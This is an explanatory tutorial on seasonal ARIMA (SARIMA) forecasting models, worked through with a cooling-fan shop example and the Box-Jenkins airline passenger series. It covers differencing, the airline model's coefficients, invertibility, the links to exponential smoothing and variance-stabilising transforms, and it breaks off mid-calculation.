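# Seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) models: how they work and when they forecast well

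## What a seasonal ARIMA model does and the ideas it rests on

A seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) model is a statistical model for forecasting a quantity that follows a repeating calendar pattern, such as monthly sales or quarterly output. ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. Statisticians developed the method between the 1920s and 1970, and economists, statistical agencies and business planners still use it.

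A shop that sells cooling fans might have six years of monthly sales figures and need a forecast for each of the next three months. A seasonal ARIMA model can produce these forecasts from the sales record alone. Its forecast for August can combine sales in the last month or two, sales last August, and the errors in earlier forecasts. Software sets the weights on these inputs to fit the six years of data. *Seasonal Models*, a set of Penn State course notes, uses the fan example to show why recent months and the same month a year ago may both help. The basic model doesn't include weather, prices or advertising, so it forecasts well only if the patterns in the sales record continue.

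### Series, seasons and shocks

The shop's sales figures form a time series, an ordered set of measurements of one quantity taken at regular intervals. Seasonality is a pattern that recurs after a fixed number of observations, such as high fan sales every summer. The number of observations in one cycle is the seasonal period, written m. It is 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern, 4 for quarterly data with a yearly pattern, and 7 for a supermarket's daily sales if Saturdays are always busy. The horizon is the time from the last observation to the month being forecast. A shop that orders in June for August has a horizon of two months.

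Part of every observation is unpredictable. This part is called the shock, written ε(t) for month t. If an unforeseen heatwave adds 40 fans to the shop's July sales, July's shock is 40 fans. The shop can't observe shocks directly, so it estimates each one with the residual, which is the month's actual sales minus the forecast the fitted model made one month earlier.

The theory assumes that shocks are white noise, meaning they average zero, have constant spread, and are uncorrelated with one another. If monthly demand for a spare part varies around 100 units with no pattern, it is white noise around a fixed level. The best forecast for such a series is its historical average, according to *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasting methods.

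Most business series have more structure than that, and autocorrelation measures it. The autocorrelation at lag 1 is the correlation between each month's value and the previous month's. At lag 12, each month is compared with the same month a year earlier. A café whose good months tend to follow good months has positive autocorrelation at lag 1. Fan sales have strong autocorrelation at lag 12 because each August's sales resemble the previous August's. The autocorrelation function (ACF) is the full set of these correlations across lags.

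A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. *Introduction to ARIMA models* (Nau, 2014) informally describes a stationary series as having no trend and a constant degree of "wiggliness". Weekly milk sales in a town with a stable population may come close. A growing firm's sales are not stationary because their average rises from year to year, and fan sales are not stationary because their average differs between August and January. Stationarity matters because forecasters estimate averages and correlations from past data and apply them to future months, which makes sense only if those quantities do not change.

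### Autoregression, moving averages and differencing

The backshift operator B, which shortens the equations that follow, moves a series back one step, so By(t) = y(t−1). Higher powers move it back further. In monthly data, B^12 y(t) = y(t−12) is the value from the same month a year earlier. Florida State University's *Backshift Notation* sets out the algebra. Powers add, so B·B^12 = B^13, and shifting a constant leaves it unchanged. Expressions in B can therefore be multiplied out like ordinary polynomials.

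An autoregressive (AR) term carries a past value of the series into the present one. With a single such term the model is an AR(1):

y(t) − μ = φ[y(t−1) − μ] + ε(t), or in backshift form, (1 − φB)[y(t) − μ] = ε(t)

Here μ is the long-run mean and φ is a coefficient estimated from the data. Suppose sales average 100 units, φ is 0.6, and last month's sales were 120. Those sales were 20 above the mean, so the forecast for this month is 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 112. Nau compares the effect to a restoring force that pulls the series back toward its mean. The return is quick when φ is near 0 and slow when φ is near 1.

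A moving-average (MA) term carries a past shock into the present value. The MA(1) model is:

y(t) = μ + ε(t) + θε(t−1), or y(t) − μ = (1 + θB)ε(t)

The coefficient θ is the fraction of last month's shock that is still present this month. A late-July heatwave might push some deliveries into August, which would make θ positive. A promotion that leads customers to buy fans early would make θ negative, because fewer of them would need one the next month. Suppose the mean is again 100, θ is 0.6, and the shop forecast 100 for last month but sold 120. The residual is 20, and the new forecast is 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 112.

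The AR and MA forecasts are equal here only because last month's forecast happened to equal the mean. An AR term depends on how high sales were, while an MA term depends on how far sales were from their forecast. If the MA model had forecast 115 for last month, the residual would have been 5 and the new forecast 103, but the AR(1) forecast would still be 112.

MA terms are unrelated to the moving average that smooths a series by averaging its last few values. Some authors, including Nau, write MA terms with minus signs, so a coefficient of 0.6 in the notation used here appears as −0.6 in theirs.

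The larger difference between the two kinds of term is how long a shock lasts. The table shows forecasts made just after the month when sales rose from a steady 100 to 120. Its last row shows a random walk, y(t) = y(t−1) + ε(t), which is an AR(1) with φ equal to 1.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA(1), θ = 0.6 | 112 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.6 | 112 | 107.2 | 104.3 | 102.6 |
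| Random walk | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The shock lasts one more month in the MA(1), fades by 40 per cent a month in the AR(1), and never fades in the random walk, which has no fixed mean to return to. Statisticians say such a series has a unit root.

Ordinary differencing remedies this by replacing each value with its change from the previous one, (1 − B)y(t) = y(t) − y(t−1). The changes in a random walk are white noise. *ARIMA models*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, shows that differencing also removes a straight-line trend. If y(t) = a + bt + ε(t), the difference is b + ε(t) − ε(t−1), which varies around the constant b. The forecaster models the changes and adds the predicted change to the last observed value. If sales were 120 and the predicted change is 3, the forecast is 123. Rebuilding a series from its changes is the "integration" in the model's name.

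A seasonal difference compares each month with the same month a year earlier, (1 − B^12)y(t) = y(t) − y(t−12). If the shop sold 500 fans last August and 530 this August, the seasonal difference is 30. A series with both trend and seasonality may need both operations, and multiplying out the operators gives

(1 − B)(1 − B^12)y(t) = y(t) − y(t−1) − y(t−12) + y(t−13)

This is the change from July to August this year minus the change from July to August last year. If July's sales were 455 last year and 480 this year, the result is 50 − 45 = 5. Analysts use plots and formal tests to decide whether a series needs one difference, both or neither.

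AR and MA terms have seasonal versions too. For monthly data, a seasonal AR term uses the value from 12 months ago and a seasonal MA term uses the shock from 12 months ago. The label SARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)m specifies the form of the model but not its coefficients. In it, p, d and q count the AR terms, ordinary differences and MA terms at short lags; P, D and Q count their seasonal counterparts; and m is the seasonal period.

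### Two simpler rivals

A simpler alternative is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season of the last cycle. It forecasts next January as equal to last January, or, for daily data with a weekly pattern, next Wednesday as equal to last Wednesday. It requires no model fitting but is harder to beat than its simplicity suggests. *Low-hanging fruit* cites work by Morlidge, who found that across several businesses half of the forecasts were no better than the even cruder naive forecast, which repeats the latest observation.

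The seasonal naive forecast also comes from a seasonal ARIMA model, SARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)12 in the notation above. It is the best possible forecast when each value equals the value one cycle ago plus white noise, y(t) = y(t−12) + ε(t). A more elaborate SARIMA model improves on it only if the extra terms capture information from recent months or past errors that last year's value lacks.

Exponential smoothing (ETS) sits between the two in complexity. In its simplest form, it keeps a running estimate of the series' level and moves it part of the way toward each new observation. In an example from Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, the forecast was 128, the actual value was 133, and the smoothing weight was 0.30, so the next forecast is 0.30 × 133 + 0.70 × 128 = 129.5. Repeating this step gives the latest observation a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.21, and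 the one before that 0.147, with the weights falling by 30 per cent at each step back. Fuller versions also update a trend and a seasonal pattern in a similar way, each at its own rate.

The method dates from the 1950s, and *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2008) still described it as the most popular family of forecasting methods in business and industry. It is closely related to ARIMA. Simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, which has one ordinary difference and one MA term, when θ equals the smoothing weight minus 1. In the Portland State example, θ is −0.70 and the last residual was 5, so the ARIMA forecast is 133 − 0.70 × 5 = 129.5, the same as before.

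ARIMA is the more general family, but it can still forecast less accurately than exponential smoothing. A larger family gives the analyst more ways to pick the wrong model, and some newer exponential smoothing models are not special cases of ARIMA. Only tests on real series can show which is more accurate.

### From Yule to the software package

The components of seasonal ARIMA models are older than the method. Udny Yule introduced autoregressive models in 1927, when he fitted one to sunspot counts, as Fuleky recounts in *A Brief History of Time Series Econometrics*. Eugen Slutsky showed that simple transformations of random shocks can produce smooth waves that look like business cycles. In 1938 Herman Wold proved the theory's central result, that any stationary series is the sum of a perfectly predictable part and a weighted sum of present and past shocks. That weighted sum may be infinitely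 long, but a few AR and MA terms can approximate it.

Peter Whittle described the general ARMA model, which has both autoregressive and moving-average terms, in his 1951 doctoral thesis, written under Wold at Uppsala. Accounts differ over who deserves credit for the model. Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, credit Wold. Stockholm University's *A brief history of time series analysis* does too, but notes that he could not derive the likelihood function needed to estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood. Whittle's contribution was largely to fill that gap. According to Kelly's *Peter Whittle*, Whittle's thesis and four papers that followed it essentially solved the problem of statistical inference for long stationary series from a linear model with normally distributed shocks. Few people noticed at the time, and Whittle later remarked that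 he had written too gnomically.

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins turned the theory into a working procedure in their 1970 book *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*. The analyst chooses a candidate model from plots of the differenced series and its autocorrelations, estimates the coefficients, and checks whether the residuals look like white noise. If they do not, the analyst tries another model. Box and Jenkins also supplied computer programs. The timing helped, because affordable computers that could do the calculations had arrived only in the mid-1960s, according to Makridakis and Hibon. Academics took up the method quickly in the 1970s, after several studies found that it could forecast better than the large econometric models of the day.

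The cycle required judgement and time. In a forecasting competition published in 1982, the expert who applied it spent about an hour on each series, which would be impractical for a retailer with thousands of products. Later software did much of this work. An algorithm that Hyndman and Khandakar published in 2008 chooses the orders automatically, and free packages for the programming languages R and Python now offer automatic selection. Commercial systems such as SAS also include ARIMA models.

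Statistical agencies also use seasonal ARIMA models to produce seasonally adjusted figures, which leave out the regular yearly pattern so that readers can compare one month with the next. Fuleky describes seasonal ARIMA modelling as a core ingredient of this work. The "ARIMA" in X-12-ARIMA, the US Census Bureau's adjustment program, refers to the model.

### The airline passenger series

One data set appears in nearly every course on the subject, and it serves as the worked example in the sections that follow. It records the number of international airline passengers, in thousands, for each month from January 1949 to December 1960, which makes 144 values. Box and Jenkins analysed it in their book, and Stoffer, in *ARIMA Models in R*, teaches seasonal modelling with it. These are the first and last years:

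| Year | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 112 | 118 | 132 | 129 | 121 | 135 | 148 | 148 | 136 | 119 | 104 | 118 |
| 1960 | 417 | 391 | 419 | 461 | 472 | 535 | 622 | 606 | 508 | 461 | 390 | 432 |

The series has a strong trend, with the monthly average rising from about 127,000 passengers in 1949 to about 476,000 in 1960. It also has a stable seasonal pattern, with a peak in July and August and a low in November. The seasonal swings grew with the traffic, and the gap between the busiest and quietest months widened from 44,000 to 232,000 over the same period. Analysts therefore usually take logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal absolute changes.

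A seasonal naive forecast for 1961 would repeat the 1960 row, with 622,000 passengers in July. Average traffic had risen every year since 1949, so that figure would probably be too low. The model that Box and Jenkins fitted to the logarithms, SARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)12, allows for growth and seasonality with only two coefficients besides the variance of the shocks. Forecasters still call it the airline model, even when they apply it to other data.

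## The model equation and what each term does

Every seasonal ARIMA model, including the airline model, is a special case of one equation. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, give it as:

Φ(B^m)φ(B)(1 − B^m)^D(1 − B)^d y(t) = c + Θ(B^m)θ(B)ε(t)

The left side differences the series and relates the result to its own past values. The right side is a constant plus a weighted sum of present and past shocks.

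| Factor | Written out | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − B)^d | 1 − B, applied d times | Takes ordinary differences |
| (1 − B^m)^D | 1 − B^m, applied D times | Takes seasonal differences |
| φ(B) | 1 − φ1B − … − φpB^p | Brings in the last p values |
| Φ(B^m) | 1 − Φ1B^m − … − ΦPB^(Pm) | Brings in the same season of the last P cycles |
| θ(B) | 1 + θ1B + … + θqB^q | Brings in the last q shocks |
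| Θ(B^m) | 1 + Θ1B^m + … + ΘQB^(Qm) | Brings in shocks from the same season of the last Q cycles |

The AR factors have minus signs because their terms have moved to the left of the equals sign. If an order is zero, its factor equals 1 and drops out. According to Stata's manual page for its *arima* command, d and D are typically 0 or 1, and the other orders seldom exceed 2 or 3.

Hyndman and Khandakar's non-seasonal equation misprints (1 − B)^d as (1 − B^d). The two are equal when d is 1. When d is 2, the misprinted factor gives the change over two months instead of the change in the monthly change.

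A SARIMA model with small orders can still use values from many periods ago. The University of New Mexico's *Introduction to Time Series Analysis* multiplies out a quarterly model with every order equal to 1, SARIMA(1,1,1)(1,1,1)4. The resulting equation includes eight past values, the oldest from ten quarters ago, and three past shocks. Four coefficients determine the weights on all eleven terms.

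### The constant

The effect of the constant c depends on how many differences the model takes. The table shows the path that forecasts approach in the long run, excluding the repeating seasonal pattern that a seasonal difference adds.

| d + D | c = 0 | c not 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | The mean of the series |
| 1 | A constant level | A straight line |
| 2 | A straight line | A quadratic curve |

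With no differencing, the mean is c divided by (1 − φ1 − … − φp)(1 − Φ1 − … − ΦP). An AR(1) with a mean of 100 and φ of 0.6 therefore has a constant of 40. Some programs report the constant and others the mean, which can make identical models look different. For one model of US wholesale prices, *SARIMAX*, a guide to the Python package statsmodels, reports a constant of 0.0943, while Stata reports a mean of 0.7498. The AR coefficient is 0.8742, and 0.0943/(1 − 0.8742) is 0.7496, so the two agree apart from rounding.

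When the series is differenced once, the constant c sets the slope of the trend. If a monthly model has D = 1, d = 0 and no AR terms, each month is on average c above the same month a year earlier, so the trend rises by c/12 a month.

A seasonal difference counts towards the trend because it contains an ordinary one:

1 − B^12 = (1 − B)(1 + B + B^2 + … + B^11)

The long factor adds up twelve consecutive months, which removes fixed seasonal effects (Bell, 2015, *Unit Root Properties of Seasonal Adjustment and Related Filters*). The remaining (1 − B) acts on the trend. A model with d = 1 and D = 1 therefore takes two ordinary differences, and its forecasts can follow a sloping line without a constant. Adding a constant bends the line into a curve, so Hyndman and Khandakar's procedure allows one only when d + D is below 2.

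The airline model leaves out the constant. SAS's *ARIMA Procedure* reports a mean of 0.000291 and a standard deviation of 0.045673 for the logged airline series after both differences. If an analyst kept that mean as a constant, forecast annual growth would rise by about 0.35 percentage points every year without limit, and the data give almost no support for such an acceleration.

### The airline model written out

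The airline model has one difference and one MA term of each kind:

(1 − B)(1 − B^12)y(t) = (1 + θB)(1 + ΘB^12)ε(t)

The right-hand factors multiply out to 1 + θB + ΘB^12 + θΘB^13. Multiplying out the left side as well and moving the past values across gives

y(t) = y(t−1) + y(t−12) − y(t−13) + ε(t) + θε(t−1) + Θε(t−12) + θΘε(t−13)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of passenger numbers. The first three terms take last month's figure and add the change between the same two months a year earlier. In June 1960 the airlines carried 535,000 passengers. From June to July 1959, traffic rose from 472,000 to 548,000, or by 16.1 per cent. The same percentage rise from 535,000 gives 621,000 for July 1960, and the actual figure was 622,000.

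The MA terms use past shocks to correct this rule, which overreacts to surprises. Suppose one July comes in 10 per cent above its forecast. Without MA terms, the forecasts for the following months would rise by the full 10 per cent. The forecast for next July would rise by 20 per cent, because the rule would also project July's faster year-on-year growth forward.

Stata estimates θ as −0.402 and Θ as −0.557, so the coefficient at lag 13 is their product, 0.224. The table shows the effect on forecasts made just after the July surprise. The percentages are approximate because the model uses logarithms.

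| Months being forecast | No MA terms | Airline model |
|---|---|---|
| The next 11 months | +10% | +6.0% |
| Next July | +20% | +10.4% |
| The 11 months after that | +20% | +8.6% |

The coefficients divide the surprise into parts. A fraction 1 + θ, or 60 per cent, becomes a lasting change in level, which accounts for the 6.0 per cent. A fraction (1 + θ)(1 + Θ), or about 27 per cent, becomes faster annual growth, which adds a further 2.7 per cent each year. Next July's forecast rises by another 1.8 per cent because the model treats part of the surprise as a change in the seasonal pattern. The closer a coefficient is to −1, the less the forecasts respond to a surprise.

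### Why the factors multiply

An unrestricted model with thirteen MA terms would have thirteen MA coefficients to estimate. The airline model sets those at lags 2 to 11 to zero and the one at lag 13 to the product of those at lags 1 and 12, which leaves two to estimate. Having fewer coefficients to estimate matters for a business with only a few years of monthly data.

The multiplicative form assumes a particular way of combining yearly and monthly dependence. The seasonal factor treats the Januaries as one yearly series, the Februaries as another, and so on, and applies the same Θ to all twelve. The non-seasonal factor then links neighbouring months, with the same θ for every pair. A ski resort's data might break this assumption if a strong December usually leads to a strong January but a strong June has no effect on July.

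The AR version makes the product term easier to interpret. Penn State gives a model with one AR term of each kind, (1 − φB)(1 − ΦB^12)z(t) = ε(t), where z(t) is the distance from the mean. It rearranges to

z(t) = Φz(t−12) + φ[z(t−1) − Φz(t−13)] + ε(t)

The seasonal prediction for a month is Φ times the value from the same month last year. The bracket is the difference between last month's value and its own seasonal prediction, and a fraction φ of that difference carries over to this month. Suppose φ is 0.6 and Φ is 0.5, and sales were 30 above the mean last July, 20 above it last August and 25 above it this July. The seasonal prediction for this August is 0.5 × 20 = 10 above the mean. The seasonal prediction for this July was 0.5 × 30 = 15, so actual sales were 10 higher than predicted, and 0.6 × 10 = 6 carries over. The forecast for this August is 10 + 6 = 16 above the mean.

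A model can instead add the seasonal term without multiplying. With the same coefficients, z(t) = φz(t−1) + Φz(t−12) + ε(t) forecasts 15 + 10 = 25. This counts July's high sales in full, even though last year's pattern already predicted part of them. Fitting the additive model to data would change its coefficients, but it would still have no lag-13 term to remove the overlap.

The term created by multiplying the seasonal and nonseasonal parts isn't always needed. Stata fits an additive model to quarterly changes in the logarithm of US wholesale prices, with MA coefficients of −0.399 at lag 1 and 0.309 at lag 4. A multiplicative model with those coefficients would also have a term of about −0.12 at lag 5, the product of the two. Both models have the same number of coefficients to estimate, so the choice depends on which describes the series better.

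The Stata manual cites Box and colleagues, who recommend starting with the multiplicative form, and Chatfield, who suggests that taking logarithms makes the seasonal effect additive. The manual uses Chatfield's point to support the additive model and advises trying both forms. But taking logarithms changes how the seasonal swings grow with the level of the series, while multiplying the factors determines which lags appear. The airline model takes logarithms and multiplies the factors, so using logarithms is not in itself a reason to drop the product term.

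### The autocorrelations it implies

The equation also predicts how the differenced series should correlate with itself, which gives analysts something to compare with the data when they choose the orders. Write w(t) for the series after both differences:

w(t) = ε(t) + θε(t−1) + Θε(t−12) + θΘε(t−13)

Shocks from different months are uncorrelated, so two values of w are correlated only if they share a shock. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance of w is

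σ²(1 + θ² + Θ² + θ²Θ²) = σ²(1 + θ²)(1 + Θ²)

Neighbouring values w(t) and w(t−1) share two shocks. The shock ε(t−1) has weight θ in w(t) and 1 in w(t−1), and ε(t−13) has weights θΘ and Θ. The covariance is therefore σ²(θ + θΘ²), or σ²θ(1 + Θ²). Dividing by the variance cancels the factor in Θ and leaves the autocorrelation at lag 1. The same steps give the others:

| Lag | Autocorrelation | With θ = −0.4, Θ = −0.56 |
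|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ/(1 + θ²) | −0.34 |
| 11 | θΘ/[(1 + θ²)(1 + Θ²)] | 0.15 |
| 12 | Θ/(1 + Θ²) | −0.43 |
| 13 | θΘ/[(1 + θ²)(1 + Θ²)] | 0.15 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

Values 11 months apart are correlated even though the equation has no shock at lag 11. For example, last August's shock affects both this August's value, through Θ, and last September's value, through θ. Penn State simulated 1,000 values from a model with θ = 0.7 and Θ = 0.6, and the autocorrelations had visible spikes at lags 1, 11 and 12.

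The variance formula is a quick check on the fitted model. Stata estimates the standard deviation of the shocks at 0.0367. With Stata's two coefficients, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0453 for the differenced series, close to the 0.0457 that SAS measured. The shocks have about two thirds of the variance of the differenced series, and the two MA terms account for the remaining third.

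### Causality and invertibility

Autocorrelations alone can't determine the coefficients. In an MA(1) model, the lag-1 autocorrelation is θ/(1 + θ²), so θ = −0.4 and θ = −2.5 both give about −0.34. Forecasters exclude −2.5 by requiring the model to be invertible. The corresponding condition for AR terms is called causality.

Both conditions require every root of the polynomials to lie outside the unit circle, meaning that its absolute value exceeds 1. A root is a number z, possibly complex, that makes the polynomial equal zero when it replaces B. For example, the root of 1 − 0.6z is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. For a factor with a single coefficient, the requirement is met when the coefficient is between −1 and 1.

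A model is causal if the roots of its AR factors all lie outside the unit circle. The differenced series is then a sum of present and past shocks whose weights shrink towards zero with age, and its forecasts approach a mean. If φ were 1.1, a shock of 20 units would instead grow to about 63 after 12 months. A φ of exactly 1 gives a root of 1, the unit root that differencing removes.

Invertibility applies the same requirement to the MA factors. It matters because MA forecasts depend on past shocks, which nobody observes. For an MA(1), the forecaster recovers them one at a time from

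ε(t) = y(t) − μ − θε(t−1)

The calculation needs a guess for the first shock, and each step multiplies the error in that guess by −θ. If θ is 0.6, an initial error of 10 shrinks to about 0.02 after a year. If θ is 1.5, the same error grows to about 1,300 and makes the forecast useless.

Starting errors fade more slowly in seasonal terms because they carry over only once a year. With Θ at −0.56, about 18 per cent of a starting error remains after three years and 6 per cent after five. How the software handles the first year therefore matters more for a firm with a short sales history.

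Roots also reveal redundant terms. The University of New Mexico sets this exercise:

y(t) = 0.4y(t−1) + 0.45y(t−2) + ε(t) + ε(t−1) + 0.25ε(t−2)

The AR side factors into (1 − 0.9B)(1 + 0.5B) and the MA side into (1 + 0.5B)(1 + 0.5B). A factor of (1 + 0.5B) cancels from each side, leaving (1 − 0.9B)y(t) = (1 + 0.5B)ε(t), which has one AR term and one MA term. The remaining roots are 1.11 and −2, so the model is causal and invertible. In the larger version, many sets of coefficients would fit equally well.

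Too much differencing makes a model non-invertible. *ARIMA models* shows that differencing an AR(1) that is already stationary adds an MA factor of 1 − B, whose root is exactly 1, so errors in the starting guess never fade. Hyndman and Khandakar's procedure rejects any model with a root below 1.001 in absolute value, which also excludes models very close to this boundary.

### Drifting, fading and fixed seasonality

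The choice of seasonal terms also determines how the seasonal pattern behaves over the years. With D = 1, the pattern can drift. In the simplest case, which Pollock writes as z(t) = z(t−12) + ε(t) in *Time Series and Forecasting*, each month equals its value a year ago plus a shock. Each calendar month therefore follows its own random walk, with one step a year. August need not stay above January, so the peak can move as customers change their habits.

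With D = 0, a seasonal AR term makes the seasonal pattern in the forecasts fade, because all twelve months share one long-run mean and each forecast is closer to it than the forecast for the same month a year earlier. Seasonal dummy variables, each equal to 1 in its own month and 0 in the rest, keep the pattern fixed by giving every calendar month its own permanent average.

Suppose fan sales last August were 20 above the yearly average, but over all the years on record August averaged 14 above it. The three approaches forecast these excesses for later Augusts:

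| Seasonal pattern | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting (D = 1, no MA term) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fading (D = 0, Φ = 0.5) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Fixed (dummy variables) | 14 | 14 | 14 |

For fans, the fading pattern is implausible because summers will stay hot, but how much it harms the forecast depends on Φ and the horizon. If Φ were 0.9, the forecast excess would be 18 after one year and about 12 after five. Hyndman and Khandakar accept this approximation. When their test indicates a stable pattern, their procedure sets D to 0 and models the seasonality with stationary AR and MA terms, which they describe as effective. This is easier to defend when forecasting the next few months than the next five years.

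A seasonal MA term lets the model represent seasonal patterns between drifting and fixed. For example, SARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,1)12 has one seasonal difference and one seasonal MA term. When Θ = −0.56, its forecast for August is a weighted average of past Augusts, with weights of 0.44, 0.25 and 0.14 on the three most recent. When Θ = 0, the forecast is last August's value, which is the seasonal naive forecast. As Θ approaches −1, the weights become more equal and the pattern stops drifting.

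Bell (1984), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Models with Monthly Means*, examines the limit Θ = −1. If y(t) is a fixed monthly average plus ε(t), the seasonal difference cancels the average and leaves ε(t) − ε(t−12), an MA term with Θ = −1. An estimate near −1 therefore suggests that the seasonal pattern is fixed and the seasonal difference is unnecessary. For the airline series, Stata's estimate is −0.557 with a standard error of 0.096, which is well away from −1 and suggests that the seasonal pattern drifts.

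Franses (1991), in *Seasonality, non-stationarity and the forecasting of monthly time series*, compared a model with both ordinary and seasonal differences against one with an ordinary difference and seasonal dummies. In simulations and on real series, the usual autocorrelation checks often failed to distinguish the two models. He also found that using both differences made forecasts worse when the seasonal pattern was fixed. Residuals that look like white noise are therefore weak evidence that the seasonal pattern drifts.

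### The overlap with exponential smoothing

The weighted average of past Augusts is a form of exponential smoothing, and the equivalence is simplest without seasons. An ARIMA(0,1,1) forecast is the latest value plus a correction, y(t) + θε(t). Write f(t) for the forecast of y(t) made one month earlier, so that ε(t) = y(t) − f(t). Substituting gives

f(t+1) = (1 + θ)y(t) − θf(t)

This is simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 1 + θ on the newest observation. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* writes the MA term with a minus sign, so the weight there is 1 − θ.

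Other linear smoothing methods have ARIMA equivalents. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, a textbook section, lists the three non-seasonal equivalents below. Holt's method updates a trend as well as a level, and the damped version flattens the trend over time. The weights α and β update the level and trend, and φ is the damping rate.

| Smoothing method | ARIMA equivalent | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | ARIMA(0,1,1) | θ1 = α − 1 |
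| Holt's linear trend | ARIMA(0,2,2) | θ1 = α + β − 2, θ2 = 1 − α |
| Damped trend | ARIMA(1,1,2) | φ1 = φ, θ1 = (α − 1) − φ(1 − β), θ2 = φ(1 − α) |

The additive Holt-Winters method, which adds a seasonal pattern to Holt's trend, is closely related to the airline model. For monthly data it is equivalent to a SARIMA(0,1,13)(0,1,0)12, which has the same two differences as the airline model and also has MA terms up to lag 13. Three smoothing weights determine its thirteen MA coefficients. The coefficients at lags 2 to 11 all equal the trend weight β. If β is zero, only those at lags 1, 12 and 13 remain, as in the airline model, although the lag-13 coefficient follows a different formula.

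Non-linear smoothing methods, such as those that multiply the level by a seasonal factor, have no ARIMA equivalent, although taking logarithms can serve a similar purpose. Hyndman and Khandakar forecast monthly visitor numbers to Australia with both smoothing and ARIMA. Their smoothing procedure, applied to the raw figures, produced a model with multiplicative seasonality and errors. They took logarithms before fitting the ARIMA model because ARIMA assumes shocks of constant variance.

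Many ARIMA models have no smoothing counterpart either. Every ETS model has at least one unit root, so none matches a stationary ARIMA model. If demand for a spare part always returns to about 100 units, an AR(1) can represent that return, but simple exponential smoothing projects the current level forward indefinitely. ARIMA models can also produce cycles of no fixed length. The University of New Mexico's example, y(t) = 8 + 1.3y(t−1) − 0.7y(t−2) + ε(t), rises and falls in irregular waves that average between nine and ten periods. OTexts therefore calls it a myth that ARIMA is more general than exponential smoothing, since it is more general only than the linear smoothing methods.

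## Transforming and differencing the series

Few business series are stationary, so the analyst prepares the data before fitting AR and MA terms. The usual order is to plot the series, set the seasonal period, handle missing values and calendar effects, stabilise the variance, take a seasonal difference if needed, and then test whether the series also needs an ordinary difference. The order matters because each step changes the data for the next.

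### Plots, gaps and the calendar

A plot shows the trend, the seasonal pattern, and whether the seasonal swings grow with the level. It also reveals data errors, which differencing would spread to other months. Suppose a clerk enters 50 fans too many for one July. Each double difference uses four months of data, so the error affects four double differences: +50 that July, −50 that August, −50 the next July and +50 the next August. If the July value is missing, the same four differences can't be calculated.

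Analysts can fill a gap by interpolation, or leave it and use an estimation routine that tolerates missing values. The forecast package for R, which contains the Hyndman-Khandakar procedure, has functions that interpolate seasonal data and replace outliers, according to its change log on CRAN, R's package archive. A month with no sales because the shop ran out of stock is also a gap, since demand was not zero.

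The seasonal period usually follows from the calendar, but weekly data are awkward because a year has about 52.18 weeks. The package's source file *R/unitRoot.R*, by Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild, rounds such a period to a whole number before taking seasonal differences. Rounding to 52 makes the seasonal pattern slip by a week every five or six years.

Months also differ in length. Airline traffic fell by 6.2 per cent from January to February 1960, from 417,000 passengers to 391,000, but the daily average rose slightly, from 13,452 to 13,483. A seasonal difference removes most of this effect because every January has 31 days. It doesn't remove the effect of the leap day, which added about 3.5 per cent to February 1960 compared with February 1959. It also doesn't remove trading-day effects, which come from the mix of weekdays in a month. A shop that closes on Sundays opens on 26 or 27 days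 in a 31-day month, a difference of nearly 4 per cent. Dividing sales by the number of open days corrects for this. Box and Jenkins modelled the airline's monthly totals without such a correction, and the worked example does the same.

### Stabilising the variance

A SARIMA model assumes that shocks have the same variance throughout. If a typical surprise is 5 per cent of sales, it grows in absolute terms as the business grows, and a transformation is needed to even it out. The Box-Cox family covers the common choices:

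w(t) = [y(t)^λ − 1]/λ if λ is not 0, and w(t) = ln y(t) if λ = 0

With λ = 1, the Box-Cox transformation only shifts the series down by 1. With λ = 0.5 it is a square root, apart from scaling and a shift, and with λ = 0 it is the logarithm. SAS offers it only for strictly positive data, so a series with zeros, such as sales of a slow-moving spare part, needs a constant added first.

The gap between July and November shows how each choice affects the airline series. The units differ between rows, so only the ratios are comparable.

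| λ | Gap in 1949 | Gap in 1960 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no transformation) | 44 | 232 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 3.9 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| 0 (logarithm) | 0.353 | 0.467 | 1.3 |
| −0.3 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.9 |

The logarithm removes most of the growth in the swings. A slightly negative λ would make the gaps in these two years a little more equal, but analysts prefer the logarithm because changes in it can be read as percentages. *Transformations and adjustments*, a textbook section, also recommends choosing a simple value of λ. Forecasts are not very sensitive to the choice, but prediction intervals can be.

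Software can also estimate λ. R-bloggers' *Major changes to the forecast package* (2011) describes two methods, one by Guerrero and one based on the likelihood. Guerrero's method chooses the λ that makes the spread within each year most nearly constant. An analyst should check the estimate before using it. *ARIMA models* reports an estimate of −1 for a series of electrical equipment orders, which would mean modelling the reciprocal of orders. The chapter wrongly treats the estimate as close to 1 and leaves the data untransformed.

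The forecaster returns to the original units by inverting the formula, using y = exp(w) for the logarithm and y = (λw + 1)^(1/λ) otherwise. The result is a forecast of the median, which for logged data is below the mean.

### Differencing the airline series

After taking logarithms, the analyst takes the seasonal difference. Traffic rose from 405,000 in December 1959 to 432,000 in December 1960, so the seasonal difference for December 1960 is ln(432/405) = 0.0645. For November, when traffic rose from 362,000 to 390,000, it is ln(390/362) = 0.0745. The ordinary difference subtracts the second from the first:

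0.0645 − 0.0745 = −0.010

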